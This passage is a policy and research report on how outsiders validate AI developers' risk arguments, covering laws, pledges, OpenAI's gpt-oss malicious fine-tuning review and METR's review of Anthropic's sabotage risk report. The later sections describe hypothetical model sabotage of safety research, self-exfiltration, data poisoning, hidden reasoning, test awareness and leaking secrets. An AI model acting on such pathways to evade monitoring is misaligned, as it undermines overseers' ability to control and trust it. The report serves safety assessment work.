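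Anthropic did not name the partners who checked its threat models, publish their findings, describe any disagreement or list what it changed in response. Its mention of useful suggestions partly meets the FDIC's test of whether validation changes anything, but readers cannot tell whether a partner found a serious gap or approved the work after a short meeting. A full list of weaknesses would have helped attackers, but the partners' names or a count of the problems found and fixed would have revealed much less.

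For misuse, Anthropic was more open about whom it had consulted. It named Deloitte, a consulting firm, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, among its advisers on biological and other weapons. It said it had learned that making such weapons takes a long time and often fails, so an attacker would mostly benefit from repeated help over many conversations. Anthropic therefore concentrated on blocking techniques that reliably defeat a model's safeguards, and put less effort into hiding single facts such as the chemical formula for sarin.

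These experts clearly influenced the threat model, but they did so by helping to build it, which the Frontier Model Forum would call supplementation. The report does not describe a separate reviewer checking the result. Anthropic also withheld the details of the threat models to avoid encouraging misuse, so outside readers could not check them either.

The policy still contained the validation clause at that point. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026, and its newer rules provide for external review of its Risk Reports.

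### How the written promises scored

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies AI risk management, scored the promises in each of the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, 0% meant that the framework did not mention the practice, and 100% meant that it met the highest possible standard. The median overall score was 18%.

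The table gives each company's overall score and its score for risk identification, the part of the study that includes threat modelling.

| Company | Overall | Risk identification |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 14% |
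| Magic | 11% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% |

One of Stelling and colleagues' criteria was whether third parties validate a company's risk models. They singled out Anthropic because its Security Standard included an expectation of outside validation for threats of theft, but noted that the company made no similar reference for its main areas of risk.

Promises of other outside checks were also weak. Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive process for outsiders to verify that security measures were sufficient, and each scored 25%. On outside verification of safeguards against misuse, OpenAI and G42 each scored 25% and Anthropic scored 10%. All twelve companies scored zero on committing not to interfere with the findings of external evaluators.

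The low scores partly reflect demanding criteria, which Stelling and colleagues describe as aspirational. They also acknowledge that risk management is younger in AI than in the industries they borrowed from. But a company that matched the best existing framework on each criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall was therefore in practices that at least one competitor had already put in writing.

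The study measures written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it promises. xAI, for example, released Grok 4 without the published evaluation results that its framework called for. The scores also don't measure the quality of a promised process, so a company could earn credit for hiring an auditor who lacked expertise or independence. The scoring involved judgement, and Stelling and colleagues published their reasons for every score. They also disclosed that SaferAI had helped G42, which came third, to write its framework.

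The study's scores apply to Anthropic's May 2025 policy, which the company has since rewritten. The February 2026 version dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally if it could not meet its safety requirements. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) defended the rewrite as a way to learn from design flaws and objected to treating the original policy as a "sacred cow". Companies need to be able to correct a bad policy, but the same freedom lets them weaken or remove a promise of outside validation before anyone has seen the results.

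## What laws, codes and government pledges require, 2025 to 2026

Between July 2025 and November 2026, AI companies took on several legal duties and several promises to governments, both of which are harder to drop than a company's own safety policy. Most concern outsiders who test models or check safeguards. None requires a company to have an independent reviewer judge its whole risk argument before release.

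| Instrument | Status in December 2026 | Outside review | What outsiders would examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Required of signatories, with two exceptions | Mainly the model |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Disclosure only | Whatever the company chooses |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted, takes effect in January 2027 | Disclosure only | Whatever the company chooses |
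| White House Accord | Voluntary pledge | Promised | Whether safety controls work |
| Paris Call | Voluntary pledge | Promised "where appropriate" | The model |

### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which roughly means risk specific to the most advanced models. The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 to help companies meet these duties. Companies can sign it or comply in another way, as Mätzler notes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The part on systemic risk is available as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Its drafters assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies.

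Signatories must always consider four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each risk, the company describes how the harm could happen, models the pathways to it, tests the AI model, and estimates how likely and severe the harm is. The Code calls the second step "systemic risk modelling" and notes that people often use the term interchangeably with "threat modelling".

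The Code requires independent outsiders to take part only in the testing. The company must give them computing power, engineering support and adequate time, which the Code suggests means at least 20 business days in most cases. Where appropriate, they also get access to the model's internal workings and to a version with the fewest safeguards. They should receive information including relevant training data and past test results, but the Code does not mention the company's threat model, which they would need in order to look for missing pathways.

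Under the Code, an independent evaluator must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must be free from its control in reaching conclusions. Evaluators also need expertise in the risk, experience of testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets if they need to see them. The Code does not define how much income from one company amounts to dependence. A paid testing firm could probably qualify if it had many customers, but probably not if it relied on a single contract.

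There are two exceptions. One allows a company to go ahead without qualified evaluators if it started looking for them early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and failed to appoint any. The company must still allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The company must not foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm. The new model must score no higher than the earlier one on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must not know of any other difference that would materially raise it. The earlier model must have gone through the Code's full process or been on the market before the Code was published. If it qualifies only because it was already on the market,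 it may never have had an outside evaluation.

This second exception relies on the company's own analysis of whether a new model opens up a different route to harm. If the company has overlooked a route, it may wrongly conclude that the new model is similar to the old one and skip the outside tests that might have exposed the mistake.

After release, signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, again unless it is similarly safe or safer. Signatories may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the agreed rules, and normally can't delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days. This improves on the company frameworks of 2025, which contained no such promise, but it protects people who start work once the model is on sale.

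The Code's rules on corporate governance come closest to requiring validation. The board, or another suitable independent body, must receive internal and, "as appropriate", external assurance that the company's processes for assessing and reducing risk are adequate. A company could commission a full review of its threat models under this provision, but it could also decide that an internal audit was enough. On security, the Code calls for independent validation that the protections work if the company's own expertise is inadequate. Anthropic's 2024 clause also covered the threat model behind the protections.

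### What the regulator gets to see

The European AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these companies, receives much more of the argument than the Code guarantees to outside evaluators. Before putting a model on the market, a signatory writes a Model Report, which must include:

- a detailed justification for judging the risk acceptable, and the foreseeable conditions under which it would no longer hold
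- the results of the threat modelling, with the main assumptions and uncertainties
- all test results relevant to understanding the risk, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test
- any available reports from outside evaluators, and the reasons for choosing those evaluators or for using none
- an account of how the company decided to proceed, and whether outside evaluators influenced the decision

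The last item resembles the bank supervisors' test of whether a validation changes anything. The first item would help a reviewer see when the argument no longer holds. The company must update the report if one of the stated conditions occurs. It must also update the report on its most capable models every six months, with some exceptions.

The company normally gives the AI Office the full text by the time the model reaches the market, leaving out only what national security law obliges it to remove. The Office may allow up to 15 more business days if the company first sends an interim version containing the justification. The company doesn't have to wait for the Office to agree with that justification. It must keep detailed technical documentation for at least ten years after the model reaches the market. The company publishes at most a summary, and only where publication is necessary to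 assess or reduce the risk.

The AI Office therefore has the material for a real validation, and since August 2, 2026 it has also had enforcement powers. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their availability, and fine a company up to 3% of its global turnover or €15 million for breaking the AI Act. A company that never signed the Code is still bound by the Act and must show by other means that it complies.

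The Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents AI companies in these matters, writes that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under the Act. The Office has also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

The EU AI Office may not have enough people to examine many arguments in depth. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the powers took effect. A year earlier, the experts who led the drafting of the Code had urged the Commission to expand the Office's AI safety unit to 100 people and warned that its staff constantly faced urgent deadlines. The Office also isn't always the first to hear of problems. 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that Brando Benifei, who handled the AI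 Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned from a company blog post that two OpenAI models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

### California and New York

*California SB 53* (2025), enacted in September 2025 and in effect since January 2026, requires disclosure but does not oblige anyone to commission an outside review. The California Legislature wrote in the law that it intended to create more transparency.

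The main duties fall on large developers, which the law firm ZwillGen describes as those with annual revenue above $500 million. When they release a new frontier model or substantially change an old one, they must publish a transparency report. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), the report must summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, give the results, and describe any third-party involvement. They must also publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them.

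That wording is broad enough to cover the reasoning about risk as well as tests of the model. But SB 53 sets no qualifications for the third parties and no standard of independence. A company could describe a two-day consultation in one line, or report that it used no third parties. It can also remove trade secrets and sensitive security information from what it publishes, but it must describe the kind of material it removed and keep the full version for five years.

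SB 53 makes voluntary promises more binding. A large developer must follow its own published framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. If the framework promises outside validation, the developer must either arrange it or remove the promise and publish the changed framework, with its reasons, within 30 days. This gives developers a legal incentive to promise little.

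An earlier version of the bill also required annual third-party audits, according to a California Assembly committee in July 2025. The audits would have started in 2030, to give the small industry of AI auditors time to grow, and would have checked only whether companies complied with their own safety protocols. The amendments of September 5 removed the audits. According to a later analysis for the California Legislature, they left a bill built on published frameworks, transparency reports, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

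The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation opposed using SB 53 as a national model. It argued in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that without robust third-party verification, the state might be able to enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. That seems right for claims about risk, because an attorney general can easily see that a report is missing but would struggle to tell whether a published one leaves out a pathway to harm.

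Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and the amended version follows much of California's SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish their frameworks and disclose the role of any third-party evaluators, but they will not have to hire any. Like California's law, the act does not define who is qualified to evaluate. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban might have forced courts to examine a company's risk argument directly.

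New York's Act creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers and publish annual reports. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The office's staff could in time develop the expertise to question companies' reasoning, as bank supervisors do, but the Act does not instruct the office to validate threat models.

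### The case for requiring more, and the objections

Both states could draw on the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025), which argued for outside checks. Governor Gavin Newsom of California had commissioned it from a group led by the computer scientists Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Tour Chayes and the legal scholar Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. The group cited tobacco companies, which misled the public about smoking even though evidence of the harm was available. In a passage that ARI quotes, they concluded that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification was needed to validate an industry's claims.

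The group also thought outsiders could find things a company would miss, because they could outnumber any company's staff, bring a wider range of expertise and have less reason to protect the product. Companies' terms of service can deter them, so the group recommended legal protection for researchers who look for flaws in good faith.

Large numbers of outsiders are useful for finding faults in a released model, because anyone with an account can test it. They help much less with a confidential threat model that only a few people may read. The tobacco example is more relevant to validation, because the companies' main failing was how they represented the evidence.

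Cost is the most common objection, and it is more convincing for small companies than for large ones. California's revenue limit already exempts small companies from most of the duties, and the Code's drafters allowed smaller firms to comply in simpler ways and to get help from the AI Office in finding evaluators. For the largest developers, delay probably matters more than fees. A 20-day public call followed by 20 business days of testing would take about eight weeks, which is a long time for a company that releases models every few months. Such a company can avoid much of that delay by looking for evaluators before the model is ready.

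Confidentiality is a better reason to limit publication than to avoid review. Details of a biological threat model could help an attacker, and details of training could help a competitor. The EU gives the regulator almost everything and the public a summary, and it requires evaluators to protect commercial secrets. A company could let a few reviewers read its threat model on the same terms. Each extra reader adds some risk of a leak, but many of the company's employees have presumably already read it.

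The shortage of qualified people is harder to answer. California's legislators would have waited until 2030 for an auditing industry to develop. The think tank interface argued that the EU should require third-party assessment by default and exempt a company only if a four-week search found no qualified assessor. This would assure new evaluation organisations of a market. The final Code closely follows this approach, which seems the better one because few firms will train reviewers for a requirement that might never take effect. However, it relies on companies to search honestly. The think tank also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, which would make it harder for a company to dismiss every candidate as unqualified.

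### Pledges to governments in 2026

The US federal government relied on voluntary agreements. In June 2026 President Donald Trump signed an executive order that lets federal agencies vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release, Newsday reported. Developers can decline to take part. The order also calls for a classified process for benchmarking models' cyber capabilities, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). This is government testing of models, although officials' knowledge of real attackers might also lead them to question a company's assumptions.

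On September 29 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia joined Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers of control. Companies monitor their models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment. An internal team checks that this monitoring works. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent board committee receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

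The outside auditor judges whether the controls work, not whether the company chose the right threats to control. A thorough auditor might raise that question anyway, but the company could keep its promise even if the auditor never did.

The Accord does better on influence, because a direct line from the auditor to independent directors gives findings a chance of reaching people who can act on them. It is much weaker on the other two conditions for effective challenge, incentives and competence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the Accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company that hired the firm that helped design its controls, agreed a narrow scope and received a favourable report would have kept its promise, as would one that paid for a demanding review by specialists.

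Desai proposes minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial ties and independent checks on the quality of reviews. These proposals address a real gap, though Desai runs a company that sells accredited AI assurance, and stricter rules on qualifications would probably bring it business. Desai also warns that an expensive process could shut out smaller developers. Private schemes of assurance levels address the related question of how deep a review went.

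Nobody can enforce the Accord. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Accord only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were accepting responsibility for safety.

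Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed another pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, on November 9. The Next Web reported that they promised outside testing "where appropriate" and promised to share alerts about serious incidents (*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, November 2026). The Call sets no deadlines and no common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Since each company can presumably decide when testing is appropriate, the Call adds little for a signatory that already follows the EU Code.

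### Proposals for a federal law

By December 2026 Congress had not made any of these promises legally binding. The dispute over how to do so became public on October 16, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating among lawmakers. In *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026), The Next Web reported that safety advocates considered Anthropic's bill weaker than the main frontier AI bill already before Congress.

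Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to hold a licence. This would let new organisations start work quickly, which matters while reviewers are scarce. It would also leave open Desai's question about qualifications and make it easier for a company to pick an undemanding evaluator. Licences are one remedy, but a law could instead set an independence test like the EU Code's or have someone other than the company choose the evaluator.

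The draft also gave evaluators' findings limited force, because the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A reviewer who finds a missing pathway has usually shown that the company's case for safety is incomplete, which falls far short of proving that a catastrophe is imminent. Advocates also objected that the bill would override some state laws. Anthropic replied that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

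Amodei proposed a broader plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Frontier companies would have to carry out risk assessments, accept outside testing and host evaluators on their premises, as Anthropic had promised in September to do itself. The government could block risky training. A company would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

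The 60-day waiting period may help validation more than any other part of the plan. Outside reviewers have often had to fit their work around release dates, and 60 days is roughly twice the time the EU Code suggests for a set of tests. Reviewers could use the remaining time to examine the argument, if the law entitled them to see it. The plan would also apply to work inside the company, where an AI system could affect its successors before any customer had used it.

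Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning that an established company was seeking rules that would suit it and burden its rivals. Anthropic could afford to meet requirements that a smaller competitor could not. A law could reduce that advantage by applying only to companies above a revenue threshold, as California's does, and by not letting companies choose their own evaluators.

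## The first outside reviews, at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2025

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic asked outsiders to check their reasoning about risk, though no law required it. OpenAI asked for comments on how it had tested its two gpt-oss models before it released them. Anthropic asked METR to review a complete argument that its models were very unlikely to commit catastrophic sabotage.

### The worst case for gpt-oss

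In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss as open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. Once such a model is released, its developer can do little about misuse. Developers of earlier open models had reported how often the models refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) objected that this tests only the released version, and that a determined attacker can train the refusals away.

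OpenAI therefore asked how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss. It assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Its researchers then trained the larger of the two models as such an attacker might, which they called malicious fine-tuning. They rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests until it almost never refused, and trained it further in biology and hacking.

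OpenAI wanted to know whether the fine-tuned gpt-oss would reach "High", a capability threshold in its frontier safety framework. In biology, a High model gives novices meaningful help making known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged that an earlier model, o3, fell short of High. On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. The two models were roughly equal at hacking. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High either.

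OpenAI also asked whether the release would give the public new biological abilities. On most tests, another open model already scored at or near the same level as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might slightly increase the danger. They had not maliciously fine-tuned the rival models, so the comparison probably overstated how much the fine-tuned gpt-oss added.

### Checking the method instead of repeating the test

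Outsiders could in principle have fine-tuned gpt-oss themselves, but few organisations besides the major AI companies have the infrastructure and expertise, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI thought a weaker attempt would reveal little about the worst case, so it asked outsiders to review its methods and results instead. That seems a fair reason, since a nonprofit can't easily simulate an attacker with millions of dollars, but it meant the reviewers had to rely on OpenAI's own experiments.

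The reviewers were METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. SecureBio also worked with OpenAI on some of the biology tests, so it was partly reviewing its own work. The reviewers read an early draft of the paper, a description of the training data, and transcripts of tests on o4-mini, another OpenAI model fine-tuned in the same way. They also had an hour to question the researchers who wrote the paper. OpenAI then took their recommendations into account when it ran the experiments on gpt-oss.

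METR (2025) calls the scope of its review "intentionally narrow". OpenAI's guidelines covered recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk, that would add a test or draw out more of the model's dangerous abilities, and that OpenAI could carry out within 14 business days. METR did not judge whether OpenAI should release the weights.

The review also left part of the threat model unchecked. At METR's request, OpenAI stated what computing power, skill and data it assumed poorly resourced attackers would have. But OpenAI didn't ask about actors with more resources than that. For example, a biology start-up might heavily retrain gpt-oss for legitimate work and then publish the new weights, which an attacker could get for free. METR notes that the review didn't cover this pathway.

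### What OpenAI changed and what it declined

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, a test of whether a model can find and fix mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3 had already beaten the expert baseline on all of the four biology tests except ProtocolQA, so OpenAI's claim that o3 and gpt-oss were below the High capability threshold seemed to depend heavily on that test.

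OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and reran all the models on it. It also trained gpt-oss on laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes, and added a similar test with questions that had not leaked into training data. The older o3 scored below the experts on the new test as well, so the conclusion depended less on ProtocolQA.

Another urgent request was to separate refusals from failures. A model scores zero on a question whether it refuses to answer or lacks the knowledge, but only a lack of knowledge is reassuring, because an attacker can remove refusals. OpenAI published results for a version of gpt-oss that it had trained only to stop refusing, so readers could tell the two apart.

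Across all the reviewers, OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and reported acting on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had marked as urgent. It gave reasons for declining the other three:

- **Let the model make several attempts at every test and keep the best.** OpenAI had done some of this already and expected little gain from doing it everywhere.
- **Drop ProtocolQA from the threshold decision, because it covers real laboratory problems imperfectly.** OpenAI replied that the test gave information no other test did, and that broader changes to its criteria were out of scope for this release.
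- **Measure how much an open model adds by answering questions that closed models refuse.** OpenAI said that closed models almost never refused the harmless stand-in questions in most of its tests, so the comparison would show little.

Readers can argue with reasons as specific as these. Anthropic's May 2025 account of its security review had given them nothing comparable.

OpenAI counted nine of METR's 17 recommendations as implemented, while METR counted eight. They disagreed about METR's request for clear criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI said it decides through a holistic process that draws on test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds", set in advance, for biology and chemistry, but it did not share them or the reasoning behind them. METR marked the request as partly addressed.

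The disagreement over criteria matters more than the difference in the count, because OpenAI's main conclusion was that gpt-oss fell below the High threshold. Reviewers who don't know where that threshold lies can check how well OpenAI measured the model, but not whether the measurements support that conclusion.

METR also needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. Outside testers must get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything, according to contract excerpts OpenAI has released. OpenAI says it uses these pre-publication reviews to protect confidential information and check facts. METR says it changed none of its conclusions but, at OpenAI's request, removed a reference to differences between the published paper and an earlier draft. The reference was part of METR's discussion of the High criteria, so readers lost some evidence on the point where METR was least satisfied.

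### Anthropic's argument about sabotage

Anthropic's safety policy would require a written case about misaligned models once a model crossed a threshold that Claude Opus 4 had not reached. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) present *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* as practice for meeting that requirement, and its reviews as a trial of how Anthropic might validate such a case. Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May and published the report on October 28, so the review could not affect the model's release. OpenAI's reviewers saw much less material, but they saw it early enough to change the tests.

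Anthropic defined sabotage risk as the risk of "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". The word "autonomous" excludes cases in which people deliberately use the model to cause harm, such as novices seeking help with a biological weapon. Each of the nine pathways is an event that could make a later catastrophe possible, such as a model secretly weakening the research meant to keep its successors safe.

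For each pathway, Anthropic (2025) estimated how often the model would have to misbehave and how complex the hardest actions would be.

| Pathway | Frequency needed | Complexity needed |
|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose, in many small ways | High | Low |
| Sabotaging a few important safety experiments | Low | High |
| Hiding weaknesses in code for later models to exploit | Low | High |
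| Poisoning the training data of later models | Moderate | Moderate |
| Leaking the developer's secrets | Low | Low |
| Copying itself out of the company and operating alone | Low | High |
| Running unauthorised copies of itself inside the company | Moderate | High |
| Sabotaging research at other large AI developers | Varied | Varied |
| Sabotaging decisions in major governments | High | Moderate |

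Anthropic then made three general claims about Opus 4:

1. It is unreliable at highly complex tasks, especially those that need more than tens of minutes of independent work.
2. On complex tasks it can't reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone tells it to.
3. It is unlikely to have dangerous goals that persist from one interaction to the next.

The claims about reliability and concealment count most against pathways with complex steps, where the model would probably fail or be caught. The claim about goals counts most against pathways that need frequent misbehaviour, since a model without lasting goals would be unlikely to keep misbehaving across many conversations.

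A model can leak secrets without taking complex steps or acting often, so the three claims offer less protection against leaks. Anthropic said this was the pathway it was least able to rule out. In one small test, it gave Opus 4 documents that seemed to expose severe wrongdoing at a fictional AI developer. The model leaked nothing in 110 runs, ten for each of 11 scenarios. Even if the runs were independent, that result would be compatible with a leak rate of nearly 3%. Reactor analysts had the same problem when they had only 300 reactor-years without a meltdown to draw on.

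Anthropic also considered leaks the pathway furthest from direct catastrophe. It counted them as a risk only because it assumes that its own success makes AI safer, which critics could reasonably dispute.

Bowman (2025), the report's lead author, explained in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* that the team had originally planned a simpler argument. They hoped to show separately that the model could not commit catastrophic sabotage, that it did not intend to, and that people would catch it if it tried. Any one of these claims would have been enough if the others failed. None was strong enough, because current models could already do "quite scary things" without monitoring, tests could not rule out rare lapses, and no leading company had all the monitoring it would need.

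The final report therefore combined partial evidence of all three kinds for each pathway. Anthropic acknowledged that a serious weakness in any one kind of evidence could raise the risk substantially. It gave no probability of catastrophe because its staff did not understand the pathways well enough to agree on one. The Lewis panel would probably have welcomed the decision to omit a figure.

### How METR graded the claims

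For each major claim in the report, METR asked whether Anthropic had provided enough clear information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR itself agreed. A company can fail one of these tests and pass another, for instance by arguing badly for a true claim.

METR also sorted its objections by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a particular claim but, in METR's view, does not affect the main conclusion. A critical issue probably affects the main conclusion.

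These severities determine the grades for information and reasoning. A claim with no issues or only minor ones is "sufficient". One significant issue makes it "non-critical", which is a confusing name because the problem is still real. A "critical" grade means at least one issue was severe enough for METR to disagree significantly with the main conclusion. METR did not grade anything in the 2025 report "critical".

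| Claim | Reasoning | Information | Does METR agree? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 adds very little catastrophic risk | Non-critical | Non-critical | Yes |
| Opus 4 is unreliable at highly complex tasks | Sufficient | Sufficient | Yes |
| Opus 4 can't reliably hide complex wrongdoing | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly |
| Opus 4 is unlikely to have lasting dangerous goals | Non-critical | Sufficient | Mostly |
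| Sabotaged safety experiments and poisoned data add little risk | Sufficient | Non-critical | Yes |
| The other seven pathways add little risk | Sufficient | Sufficient | Yes |

The grades show readers where the argument is weak, which a single verdict would not. But they depend partly on what the reviewer already believes. METR had made its own measurements of how long a task Claude models could complete, and it knew how earlier models had behaved. A reviewer with such reasons for confidence can call a large gap in a company's argument non-critical, while someone without METR's background knowledge might grade the same gap more harshly.

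### What METR saw

METR's official review began on August 20, 2025. Anthropic gave a small METR team both the unredacted draft and the version it planned to publish, along with samples of data from its tests of Opus 4's behaviour and the evidence it had used to decide that the model was below its threshold for autonomy. METR also received a draft review by Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team and permission to talk to Apollo Research, which had tested an early version of the model.

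METR had both the redacted and unredacted versions of the report, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Anthropic had removed small passages about how it trains models, how it filters training data, how its models differ and what its researchers were working on. METR agreed that these passages could help competitors or people planning misuse. It asked Anthropic to summarise the redacted evidence on how much more capable Opus 4 was than its predecessor, because that evidence affected the conclusion, and Anthropic added a description.

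METR also sent Anthropic an assurance checklist, as it had earlier done with OpenAI for an evaluation of GPT-5, and asked for a brief explanation of each answer. Among the assumptions were these:

- Anthropic had not trained the model in a way that would quietly lower its scores on dangerous abilities.
- The model did not do unusually large amounts of computation between one visible word and the next, where nobody could read its reasoning.
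- Nobody had seen it deliberately perform badly, or reason about doing so, at any point in training.
- Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning would look clearer or more innocent than it was.
- METR's access to the model was good enough to bring out roughly its best performance.
- Anthropic was not withholding anything else that researchers would consider essential.

The questions are useful partly because it is easier to omit an awkward fact from a report than to deny it in writing when asked. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees read the answers, so that anyone who knew an answer was wrong could object. The public cannot check the answers because METR was unable to publish them.

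To test Anthropic's answers further, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers with relevant knowledge and let METR contact them and other employees privately. By publication, METR had interviewed only one person and found no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a weak check on answers across so many technical subjects.

### The answer that was wrong

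METR asked for more detail on five matters, including how Anthropic had checked its monitors and how it had estimated the growth in computing power between models. It also asked about early versions of Opus 4 that sometimes behaved like a deceptive AI, probably because they had been trained on published transcripts from Anthropic's own research. When METR asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report, Anthropic said it had received no reports of non-compliance related to sabotage. METR could not verify the computing power figures.

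The remaining question led Anthropic to correct its report. Opus 4 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and Anthropic relies on reading that text to catch bad intentions. If training penalises a model for writing down bad thoughts, the model may learn to leave them out and still act on them. Anthropic had said in its checklist answers that the training pressure on this reasoning was negligible.

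When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated and found that the pressure might not have been negligible. The published report states that training "did apply some optimization pressure" that probably discouraged the model from revealing harmful information in its reasoning. Anthropic attributes the mistake to "internal miscommunications" that became clear only because of METR's questions. The company had already moved away from this kind of training in its newer models, and says the work with METR sped up some of the changes.

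This is the best evidence from 2025 that an outside review could improve a company's knowledge of its own model. The review also meets the bank supervisors' test, because it changed both the document and the company's practice. The checklist alone would not have been enough, since Anthropic's first answer was wrong, though apparently honest. METR found the error by asking for the details behind a reassuring answer. But the correction also came from Anthropic, and METR had no separate way to measure the training pressure.

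### The issues that remained

An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version lists 9 and 3. Some of the final issues were new, so more than 11 of the original 23 were no longer on the list. METR says Anthropic's published report addresses many of the problems it had raised, but METR gives only the totals for the earlier draft, so readers can't tell which significant problems Anthropic fixed. When METR (2026) reviewed a later sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, it published separate reviews of the two versions it had received.

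One of the three significant issues concerned hidden motives. Anthropic had argued that a deceptive Opus 4 would have revealed its deception because it would need to work out its strategy in writing. METR replied that keeping quiet about a bad goal might not take any strategy, since training could make it a habit, much as a person can avoid a subject without planning to. The correction about training pressure made METR's argument more plausible.

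In about 5% of the conversations in one set of automated tests of its behaviour, Opus 4 showed clear written signs of knowing it was being tested. Anthropic saw no significant change in its behaviour when this happened, but METR objected that the model might recognise a test without writing anything about it. Anthropic's claim that Opus 4 was bad at deception covered only complex tasks, and recognising a test may be a simple one. METR thought this cast meaningful doubt on Anthropic's argument, which relied heavily on these tests to show that the model had no dangerous goals.

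METR's other significant issue was that Anthropic had rated how complex each kind of sabotage would be without explaining how it reached the ratings. This mattered most for sabotaging safety experiments and poisoning training data. The difficulty of both depends on the company's precautions, and METR thought current models might manage them if there were none. An outsider therefore needs to know what the precautions are before accepting that either task is hard.

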